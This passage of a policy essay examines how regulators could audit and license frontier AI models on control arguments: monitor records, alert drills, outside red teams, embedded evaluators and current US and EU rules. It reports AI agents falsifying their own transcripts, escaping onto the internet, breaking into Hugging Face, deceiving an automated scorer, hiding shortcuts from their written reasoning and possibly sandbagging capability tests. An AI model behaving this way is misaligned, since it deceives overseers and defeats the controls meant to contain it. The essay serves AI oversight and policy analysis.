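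The auditor then has to establish that the monitor's records are genuine. OpenAI's agents have falsified entries in some of their own transcripts. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It recommended that companies treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. For an audit, this means checking that no model can alter the records its monitor reads.

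### Following the alerts

Next, the auditor takes a sample of alerts and traces what people did about each one. The auditor should choose the sample. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, all the private evidence METR used came from Anthropic.

A modest sample is enough to find common failures. If staff mishandle 5% of alerts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If they mishandle 1%, the auditor needs about 300 for the same chance. The sample should include alerts that an automatic filter dismissed before anyone saw them. The auditor should also read some records that raised no alert, since anything the monitor missed will be found only there.

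Serious alerts are rare, so the auditor should stage some. If the auditor arranges 20 harmless incidents without warning and staff stop all 20, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that staff act on at least 86% of such alerts. In the earlier example of a model with a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection per attempt, the risk of eventual success is 4.8% if staff always act and about 5.5% if they act 86% of the time. Twenty drills can therefore remove most of the doubt about the response, at least for familiar kinds of alert.

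OpenAI's responders failed to handle an unfamiliar kind of incident on 27 June, when they let the test continue. Some of the staged incidents should therefore look unlike any the staff have practised.

### Bringing in independent attackers

The developer's own red team may lack skill or motivation, so the regulator should commission attacks from outsiders. In October 2026, for example, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had taken three weeks to find. OpenAI said it had patched the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

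Under a licence, the testers should return to check the repairs before the regulator accepts them. They should try new attacks as well as the old ones, because a patch may block one attack without fixing the underlying weakness. METR's similar three-week test at Anthropic in the spring also found new vulnerabilities. Two successful searches by such small teams suggest that more weaknesses remain at both companies. If a regulator refused every applicant whose safeguards had a flaw, it would probably refuse them all, so it has to judge how much harm each flaw would allow and how quickly the company fixes it.

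The regulator should choose and pay the testers, perhaps from licence fees, so that they do not depend on the developer for their next contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Solaiman adds that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. A licence should therefore require the developer to keep a copy of each tested model. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

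### Notice of changes, and suspension

Clymer and colleagues want auditors to continuously investigate whether a safety case still holds, and regulators to revoke approval immediately if new evidence invalidates it. They expect conditions to change after approval because users may find new ways to make a model misbehave, and a model that keeps learning may become more dangerous.

Some laws already require developers to report serious incidents, but an ordinary change can also make a control argument fail. The developer should give notice before it replaces the model, widens its permissions or alters the monitor, and should repeat the relevant tests before the change takes effect. Voluntary disclosure covers less than this. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six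 months. These reports help outsiders understand what can go wrong, but an auditor also needs to know about changes that have not yet caused problems.

The right response depends on which premise has failed:

| Premise | Evidence that it has failed | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards cover all licensed work | Unexplained computing, or a team working outside the monitored system | Stop the uncovered work immediately |
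| The running system matches the tested one | A new model, permission or monitor without a new test | Order a return to the tested version |
| Staff act on alerts | A serious alert that nobody investigated properly | Narrow the model's permissions until staff pass new drills |
| The red team is good enough | Outsiders succeed with a kind of attack it never considered | Suspend the licence until a wider test succeeds |
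| The weights are secure | Theft, or a copy nobody can explain | Suspend the licence and warn other governments |

Suspension works badly in the last case, because it cannot recall a stolen copy. In the other cases, it works only if the company can comply without too much disruption to its business. A developer whose customers rely on the model will resist a complete shutdown, so the licence should name a more restricted form of use that the auditors have already tested and the company can fall back on.

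Researchers disagree about how rigid the triggers should be. Clymer and colleagues want to turn general guidelines into hard standards wherever possible, as in aviation, where one standard requires a navigation system to estimate an aircraft's position to within ten nautical miles at a given reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that such standards are static, whereas a safety case should change with the system, and that regulators adopted safety cases because they are flexible. Their objection is strongest at the approval stage, when nobody knows the best way to contain a new model. It is weaker for suspension, because a company with money at stake can usually find an argument that a safeguard's failure did not matter, and a rule written in advance leaves less room for that argument.

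### Why auditors need training records

A monitor can appear to improve while becoming less useful. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts.

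An auditor who saw only the monitor's reports would have thought the model was behaving much better. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake also affects Schulz's two-part argument for reasoning monitors, which assumes that a dangerous plan will leave a readable trace. A developer can accidentally weaken that assumption while its monitor continues to run normally.

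The auditor therefore needs to know what the developer rewarded and penalised during training, when it changed those rules, and whether any of them applied to written reasoning. It also needs tests in which it can tell from the model's actions alone whether the model took a shortcut. It can then compare those actions with the written reasoning to estimate how much the model leaves out. Google disclosed its error voluntarily, and an outsider with access only to the finished model would have had little chance of tracing the cause.

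After a serious incident, investigators may need to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data automatically to see how often similar behaviour occurred. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a regulator could not do one at every inspection. Checking the record of rewards and penalties takes much less work and would have been enough to find Google's mistake.

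### Hearing the case against the applicant

An audit can confirm every claim in a safety case and still miss a danger that the case leaves out. Clymer and colleagues propose their opposing "risk case" to expose such gaps. The idea draws on the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that work on the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. But those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

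A regulator would make the same mistake if it accepted a developer's claim that a model is safe because its record is clean. An expert assigned to argue that the aircraft was dangerous would have had no reason to accept 30 years of flying as proof that it was safe.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund capable red-teaming organisations to write risk cases, so that experts put at least as much effort into the case against approval as into the case for it. The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person. The proposal is modelled on the FDA's advisory committees, in which outside experts deliberate, often with members of the public, and then vote formally. Discussion that reveals no trade secrets goes on the public record.

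For a control argument, the opposing team could look for harms missing from the applicant's list, or for a single fault that would disable several safeguards at once. It could also describe plausible attacks that the red team never tried. The team would not have to prove that the model would carry out these attacks, because the applicant has agreed to assume that the model is hostile. The applicant would have to show that the safeguards stop each attack or that the model cannot perform it.

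Feakins and colleagues, who object to risk cases, would guard against such failures differently. They use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that rubber-stamps a decision, and they think a case avoids this when it records how the developer actually managed risk from the start of development. In their view, developers should first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from those that remain. Developers should also log each hazard and what they did about it, and a named risk owner should decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

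British safety law adds a test that an AI regulator could borrow. An operator must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule, a developer must do more than show that its risk is below a limit. An auditor can ask why it did not monitor one more group of employees or remove one more permission. A dated hazard log would also show, for example, whether OpenAI's staff recorded the unauthorised internet access they saw in May as a danger, and who decided to accept it.

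A hazard log and a risk case would reveal different failures. The log records what the company knew and how it responded, but it would omit any danger that nobody there thought of. An opposing team may think of that danger, but without the log it cannot tell whether the company ignored earlier warnings. The Ministry of Defence, which rejected risk cases, may also have had less need for them because it had its own engineers and decades of accident records. A new AI regulator would have neither, so it would have good reason to ask for both a log and a risk case.

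### Auditors inside the company

Two companies began to let outside assessors work on their premises in late 2026. Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

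Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison holds for access but not for power. A bank cannot choose the government agency that examines it or end the agency's visits, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily.

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal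 deployment, and assess whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Apollo's project would produce some of the evidence that a control argument needs, especially on internal deployment and detectable reasoning. Transluce's project would mainly help a reviewer judge an alignment argument. Neither project covers weight security, which a control argument also requires.

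OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to accept any, but he thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but the accord committed companies to less than Altman promised. A regulator could not rely on either arrangement to continue, since a company that offers access voluntarily can narrow it.

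Redaction limits what the public can learn, but assessors can at least say how much is missing. In its November review of automated research at Anthropic, METR was free to disclose that the company had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on the hidden evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its earlier review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. Apollo has secured a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

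In a licensing system, the regulator rather than the applicant should decide which information is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Assessors who spend months in a company may come to share its outlook. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which can discourage an assessor from hoping for a job there. A regulator could also rotate its inspectors and have a second team with no ties to the company review some of their conclusions.

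### Employees who talk to auditors

Auditors also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak and Balesni had helped write the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information.

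The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

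It is unclear from the public record who is right. A developer has good reasons to control information about its safeguards, since a leak could help someone defeat them. But whatever the reasons for these dismissals, employees elsewhere may now hesitate to tell an auditor more than they have to. That would especially harm an audit of control, because in many of the failures of 2026, the first sign was something odd that a few employees noticed.

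A licence could reduce this uncertainty by specifying what employees may always tell the auditor and providing a secure channel for doing so. The company could still punish employees for leaks to anyone else, but not for answers given through that channel. The auditor should also be able to interview staff without a manager present, and the regulator should review the dismissal of anyone who has recently spoken to its inspectors. Feakins and colleagues would probably agree that audits should cover such matters. They argue that a safe organisation matters more when systems are more capable, and they criticise a suggestion that arguments about organisational culture suit only less capable systems.

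### Can AI judge a safety proposal?

An auditor may face millions of transcripts and a safety case hundreds of pages long, so it will be tempted to let AI do much of the reading. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge the quality of safety work by asking them which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

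With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from luck. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, even though models had by then improved greatly in fields where a computer can check the answer.

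If a human reviewer picks the better proposal 77% of the time, a regulator should not leave a close decision to one person. A majority of three such reviewers would be right about 87% of the time if their errors were independent. Under the same assumption, a majority of three AI reviewers who are each right 60% of the time would be right only about 65% of the time. Copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so even 65% is too high.

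Choosing between two proposals differs somewhat from judging a safety case, and a model might do better with detailed criteria. For now, the regulator should use AI for work that a person can check, such as searching transcripts for possible incidents or comparing a live configuration with the tested one. People should decide whether the red team was good enough and whether the safety argument is sound. They should also check the AI's searches, because the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view.

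### Inspections between rival states

Checking safeguards becomes harder if the inspectors answer to more than one government. A national regulator can require a developer to reveal everything about its safeguards, but an international one would have to persuade a state to reveal them to foreigners, some of whom might work for a rival's intelligence service. In 1999, for example, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections as cover for spying on Iraq.

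A full description of the safeguards would help anyone who wanted to steal the weights, and a published one might end up in the model's training data. Inspectors might also learn how to build a better model. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because of a similar worry about competitors, and a government would have the same worry about another country's developers.

Anyone who holds such information becomes a target too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An inspectorate with details of every major developer's safeguards would attract much more capable attackers.

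Arms control offers some ways to limit what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and limit how many buildings inspectors can choose to enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to address their concerns by other means. An AI inspector could similarly check hashes of the safeguard files without reading them, compare the computing totals with the developer's list, and pick a few clusters at random to visit. The inspector could also bring sealed test attacks for the host's staff to run, and receive only the results.

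These methods can show that a safeguard exists, covers the declared work and has not changed since the last visit, but they show much less reliably whether it is good enough. A control evaluation is most convincing when the red team knows everything about the safeguards, but foreign inspectors who know little about them can mount only weaker attacks. As a compromise, the host country's regulator could run the full test while foreign inspectors check the rest. Foreign governments would then have to trust that regulator not to favour its own country's companies, which would be hard for rival governments to do.

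States may also weaken an inspectorate by excluding some of its staff. States that accept IAEA inspections can object to individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced ones. With AI, losing a few inspectors could matter even more, because very few people outside the companies know how to attack a frontier developer's safeguards. METR used one person to test the monitoring at Anthropic and two to test it at OpenAI.

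Most governments have no such experts. Few of the countries that signed the September 2026 call for international control have a frontier developer whose staff they could consult or recruit. A shared inspectorate could hire specialists that no small country could afford. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which gives some idea of the scale of funding involved. But many of those specialists would come from the countries and companies under inspection. Smaller states could ask for a published account of each disagreement among the inspectors, with the technical secrets removed, so that they at least know when the experts are divided.

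## Do existing rules and proposals accept control arguments, and should they?

No international body licenses or inspects frontier AI. The leaders' call of September 2026 only asks governments to explore creating one, and the UN's scientific panel on AI, set up in 2025, assesses evidence but has no authority over developers. The rules in force come from the European Union and a few American states. They let a developer go ahead without permission as long as it explains how it manages the risks. These rules give some weight to safeguards, but none specifies how well the safeguards must work against a misaligned model.

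### What the rules in force require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and identifies four duties common to all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing at least a redacted version of it, assessing the risks of the developer's models, and taking measures to reduce those risks. A control argument would fit under the last duty, since monitoring and isolation reduce risk. But a developer could fulfil all four without testing its safeguards against a model that was trying to defeat them.

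The EU comes closest to asking for a safety case. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must assess risks that include loss of control. When they release a model, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk that remains after safeguards. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer could put a control argument in this report, and a change of monitor or permissions is the kind of condition it would have to list. However, the developer first judges whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission does not approve models in advance, though it can have them restricted or withdrawn.

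California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses misaligned models more directly. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state can fine a developer for violating its framework, but cannot stop a model because the framework is too weak. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in its final form. CSIS reports that both legislatures considered requiring outside evaluation and dropped it, while Illinois included it in its recently approved SB 315.

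The rules also differ in which incidents developers must report. The table includes the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is not law but is the main federal bill before the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Rule | Misbehaviour by a model that a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, or serious harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a breach |
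| California SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or deception that defeats the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt, or the same kind of deception | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |

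California's definition leaves a large gap. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the deception METR saw in the agents' records was aimed at an automated scorer. The incident therefore probably met neither of California's conditions, which fits Booth's report that no law obliged OpenAI to disclose it. The federal bill would narrow the gap, but it does not define loss of control, so a company could still argue that agents roaming its own test network were under control.

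Under all these rules, a developer with poor monitoring will also have less to report, because it cannot report incidents it has not noticed. Under the House bill, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into someone else's system in January, so even a prompt report would have come about seven months after the incident.

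### Is the United States already licensing models?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find serious software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered a compulsory review before release, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only once they had "been proven safe". President Trump's order of 2 June instead provides for a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government early access. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

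Critics think the denial means little in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites the events that followed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The government reportedly finished the rules for its voluntary scheme in early August but did not publish them. The think tank accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that no company could feel free to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

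In practice, OpenAI showed the government its model, waited, and launched widely once officials were satisfied, which is close to what happens under a licence. The administration can fairly reply that, in law, the order obliges nobody to seek approval, that OpenAI agreed to the delay, and that export controls are a separate power, which the government had used against one company.

The scheme lacks the parts of a licensing review that would allow a fair assessment of a control argument. Applicants cannot look up the standard they have to meet or submit a safety case against it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials gave any weight to monitoring or containment. The initial worry was that people would use Mythos for hacking, which requires different safeguards from those against a misaligned model. The scheme also focuses on release, although a developer's internal use of a model carries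 risks too. On the day Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had been cleared, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on that model, escaped onto the internet for a second time during an internal test.

The Center for American Progress is most concerned that a president could abuse power over AI models, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a model, or by holding back a company while clearing its competitor. The Center still wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

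### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains a power of roughly this kind. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. It was still in committee in September. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broader draft that the bill's two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a few weeks earlier. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that companies could regulate themselves. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

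Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license "independent verification organisations" rather than models, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months, cover internal use as well as release, and have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. METR and other evaluators now get such access only by invitation. This requirement would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that spent heavily on a frontier model but had little revenue because it used the model only internally would not need a verifier.

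The House bill also sets an unusual safety standard, under which a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, even though its risk is ten times Clymer and colleagues' illustrative limit of 0.1%. A control argument would be easier to make under this standard, and easiest for the most profitable models, which may also have the widest permissions.

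The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. This provision is relevant to the worry that a red team may no longer be as capable as the model, but it depends on somebody recognising that the methods are obsolete.

A verifier that finds a weakness recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to reply with what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets no separate penalty for a developer that replies on time but does too little. If the verifier believes a catastrophe may be imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

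The Secretary could then issue an emergency order restricting a model's training, internal use or release. The order could depend on particular safeguards, for example by allowing a company to use a model only while a specified monitor is running. That would be much like a licence based on control. But a licence applicant has to persuade the regulator that its model is safe, whereas the Secretary has to show at a hearing that the evidence supports the emergency restriction. If the developer had done little monitoring, the Secretary would not have much evidence. The first order also lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding of imminent risk.

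The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some informal pressure of the kind used in June, but the government could still impose an export control by citing a different reason.

The Hugging Face incident has influenced the debate. The Republican sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited it in a statement from Lori Trahan's office as the kind of event that should not stay "behind closed doors". Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add containment requirements, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A separate bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. States have mostly abandoned kill-switch requirements, and CSIS found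 none in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Yet many control arguments assume that the developer can stop its model, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed in September.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that the sponsors dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. A company could fire an employee for sending the government a confidential incident report. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call described a three-year limit on the override, but the July text has no end date.

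### Plans to license or prohibit

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* that Britain's AISI become a licensing authority with the power to refuse applications. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the federal bill. GPT-4 would have needed one. Data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second would also need a licence. A data centre at that threshold would take about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the plan would cover many sites too small for frontier training.

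The plan bars any AI system for which "a robust safety case cannot be made" about its dangerous abilities. ControlAI's American version contains a drafting error that reverses this sentence, so that as written it would permit only systems that lack a safety case, though the intention is clear. Neither version explains what makes a case robust or whether it may rest on safeguards, so a control argument could qualify in principle. ControlAI's stated purpose of keeping AI systems predictable and controllable supports that reading.

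Other prohibitions would limit what such an argument could justify. AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks would be banned, so a control argument could not justify licensing one. AI systems would also be banned from improving or developing other AI systems. Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical agent, which prepares data for training other models inside an AI company, would therefore probably be illegal however well the company monitored it. A model's access to outside networks would also be illegal if the regulator judged that access unsafe, even with the developer's authorisation.

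The plan is too lenient towards control arguments in one respect. A company building an application on a licensed model would get automatic approval if it did not significantly improve the model's abilities. But giving a model access to a company's email or payment system can invalidate a control argument without changing the model's abilities, so the regulator would also need to review changes to the model's permissions.

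The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligent AI instead of licensing it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law.

Under a ban defined by abilities, a developer has to show that its system lacks the prohibited abilities, which is an inability argument. Showing that its safeguards are excellent does not help. The government would not have to judge red teams, but it would still have to worry about hidden abilities. A developer would have a strong incentive to get a low score on ability tests, and so might a model with the goal of remaining in use.

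### The case for licences based on control

Supporters can say that a regulator is already able to test control by having attackers try to get past the developer's safeguards, as outside testers have done at Anthropic and OpenAI. No comparable test can show that a model's aims are good. Opponents reply that being able to run a test does not make its result sufficient, and that a regulator may be drawn to control because testing it produces numbers.

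The pessimistic assumption behind control also helps people who disagree about AI agree on a licence. Suppose one reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model would attack, another thinks 50%, and both believe that a successful attack would cause a catastrophe. If the safeguards let through one attack in a thousand, the reviewers put the total risk at 0.001% and 0.05%, both within a limit of 0.1%. If the safeguards let through one in twenty, the figures are 0.05% and 2.5%. Only the first is within the limit, so the reviewers would have to resolve their disagreement about the model's aims.

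So the advantage holds only when the safeguards are very good. Otherwise, a developer has to add evidence about the model itself, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. If a regulator accepted the combined evidence as a control argument, it could end up trusting the model without having decided to.

Supporters also argue that control gives developers more time to work on alignment. Developers can study a capable model while keeping it contained, and use it to speed up the research. Refusing a license would leave researchers studying weaker models that may not have the same problems.

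Whether control gives researchers time to do more alignment work depends on how people use the licensed models. Suppose that without the models' help, developers would build a system too dangerous to control in four years. If the models make alignment research three times as fast and other AI development twice as fast, the dangerous system arrives in two years, by which time researchers have done the equivalent of six years of alignment work. If the models instead make alignment research twice as fast and other development three times as fast, the system arrives in 16 months, after the equivalent of two years and eight months of alignment work. Researchers would have done four years of work without the models, so the licence would have left the world less prepared. A regulator could avoid this by licensing the models only for safety research, but most companies want them for much more than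 that. The regulator would also have to guard against a model that sabotages the research.

### The case against them

The simplest objection is that a regulator should not license a machine that it suspects might try to kill people. Airlines do not carry passengers on an aircraft that would crash if the crew stopped watching it, and it seems strange to hold AI to a lower standard. Supporters can answer that societies do permit dangerous activities in secure conditions, such as research on deadly pathogens. They can add that a reviewer can accept a control argument without believing that the model is hostile. The argument shows that licensing the model would still be safe if a favourable judgement of it turned out to be wrong.

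That answer works better for a research laboratory than for a whole economy. A laboratory can destroy a pathogen sample without much loss. Once hospitals, banks and the developer's own engineers depend on a model, switching it off does serious harm, and managers will hesitate to do it. The control argument depends on the developer's ability to stop the model, and that ability becomes less credible as the model becomes more useful.

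Control also requires people to stay careful for as long as the model runs. If staff receive one serious alert a week and have a 99% chance of handling each one correctly, the chance of a year without a mistake is 0.99⁵², or about 59%. Most mistakes would be harmless, because most alerts would not involve a real attack. But a misaligned model could learn when people respond slowly and wait for such a moment. Regulators do license nuclear power stations, which also need years of careful work from their staff, but a reactor cannot deliberately exploit staff lapses.

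Better routines, such as staged incidents and automatic shutdowns, can partly meet this objection. But the September escape at OpenAI happened after the company had tightened its rules. Opponents can reasonably ask how many such repairs a company should need before it may rely on containment for a more dangerous model.

The most serious objection is that control may fail without warning, since a red team can keep finding no problems after the model has outclassed it. Supporters of control reply that alignment tests and inability arguments can also fail without warning. They are right, and a regulator that rejected control while accepting alignment tests would gain little protection. But this reply does not answer people who would rather nobody built the model, since only refusing a license, if developers obey, entirely avoids the risk of misjudging the evidence.

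### Limited approval

A third position is to accept control arguments for some uses, for a fixed period, and together with other evidence. Clymer and colleagues come close to this position, since they treat moderately strong arguments as sufficient only in combination. Under such a licence, a company might use a model to search for software faults on disconnected machines for six months, as long as the model was also poor at covert reasoning and had behaved well in alignment tests. The company would need another approval and a stronger case to let the model write training code.

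With this approach, the regulator does not have to claim that the safeguards would hold against any future model, and the developer gets something useful without having to prove its model trustworthy. A short period also leaves less time for the model to become indispensable or for people to grow careless. Staged approval of training follows the same logic.

Opponents can object that temporary permissions rarely stay limited. After two terms without incident, the company will ask for wider access, and the regulator will find it awkward to refuse. The US government cleared the wider launch of GPT-5.6 within two weeks of asking for a limited one. Each extension may look small, even if nobody would have approved the final set of permissions at the start. Regulators could guard against this by reviewing every extension as if it were a first application. That would take more staff, and supporters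 of limited approval seldom say where governments would find them.

The different kinds of evidence may also fail together, for example if the model recognises the tests and hides its abilities. The combination is more convincing if at least one kind, such as a physical inspection of the machines' connections, does not depend on the model's cooperation.

### What the two sides disagree about

Evidence could help resolve some of the dispute. Unannounced drills would show how often staff at AI companies act on a real warning. If they nearly always did, even when the warning was unfamiliar, the objection about diligence would be much weaker. Companies could also publish how much their models speed up alignment research compared with their other work, which would help settle whether control gains useful time. It is harder to find out whether red teams are still better attackers than the models,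 but comparing the weaknesses each finds would give some indication.

People also disagree about what would happen after a refusal. The Speaker of the House told reporters that a moratorium on AI development would make America "lose our edge to China", Roll Call reports. Suppose a licensed model carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe and a less careful competitor's model would carry 5%. Refusing the licence raises the total risk only if it makes the competitor more than ten percentage points more likely to build its model. If the competitor would build it anyway, the refusal lowers the total risk, unless the licensed model would have helped protect people from the competitor's.

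This calculation favours an international system, in which a refusal in one country would be less likely to help a careless developer in another. For the same reason, someone might support a worldwide ban and still prefer a control-based licence to a ban in one country alone. Neither the United States nor China had signed the September call for international control.

Regulators who agreed on all these facts and accepted every measurement in a control argument could still reach opposite decisions under different proposals, because the proposals give different weight to the benefits of AI. The FRONTIER Act would let large benefits justify a catastrophic risk, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not, however large the benefits.
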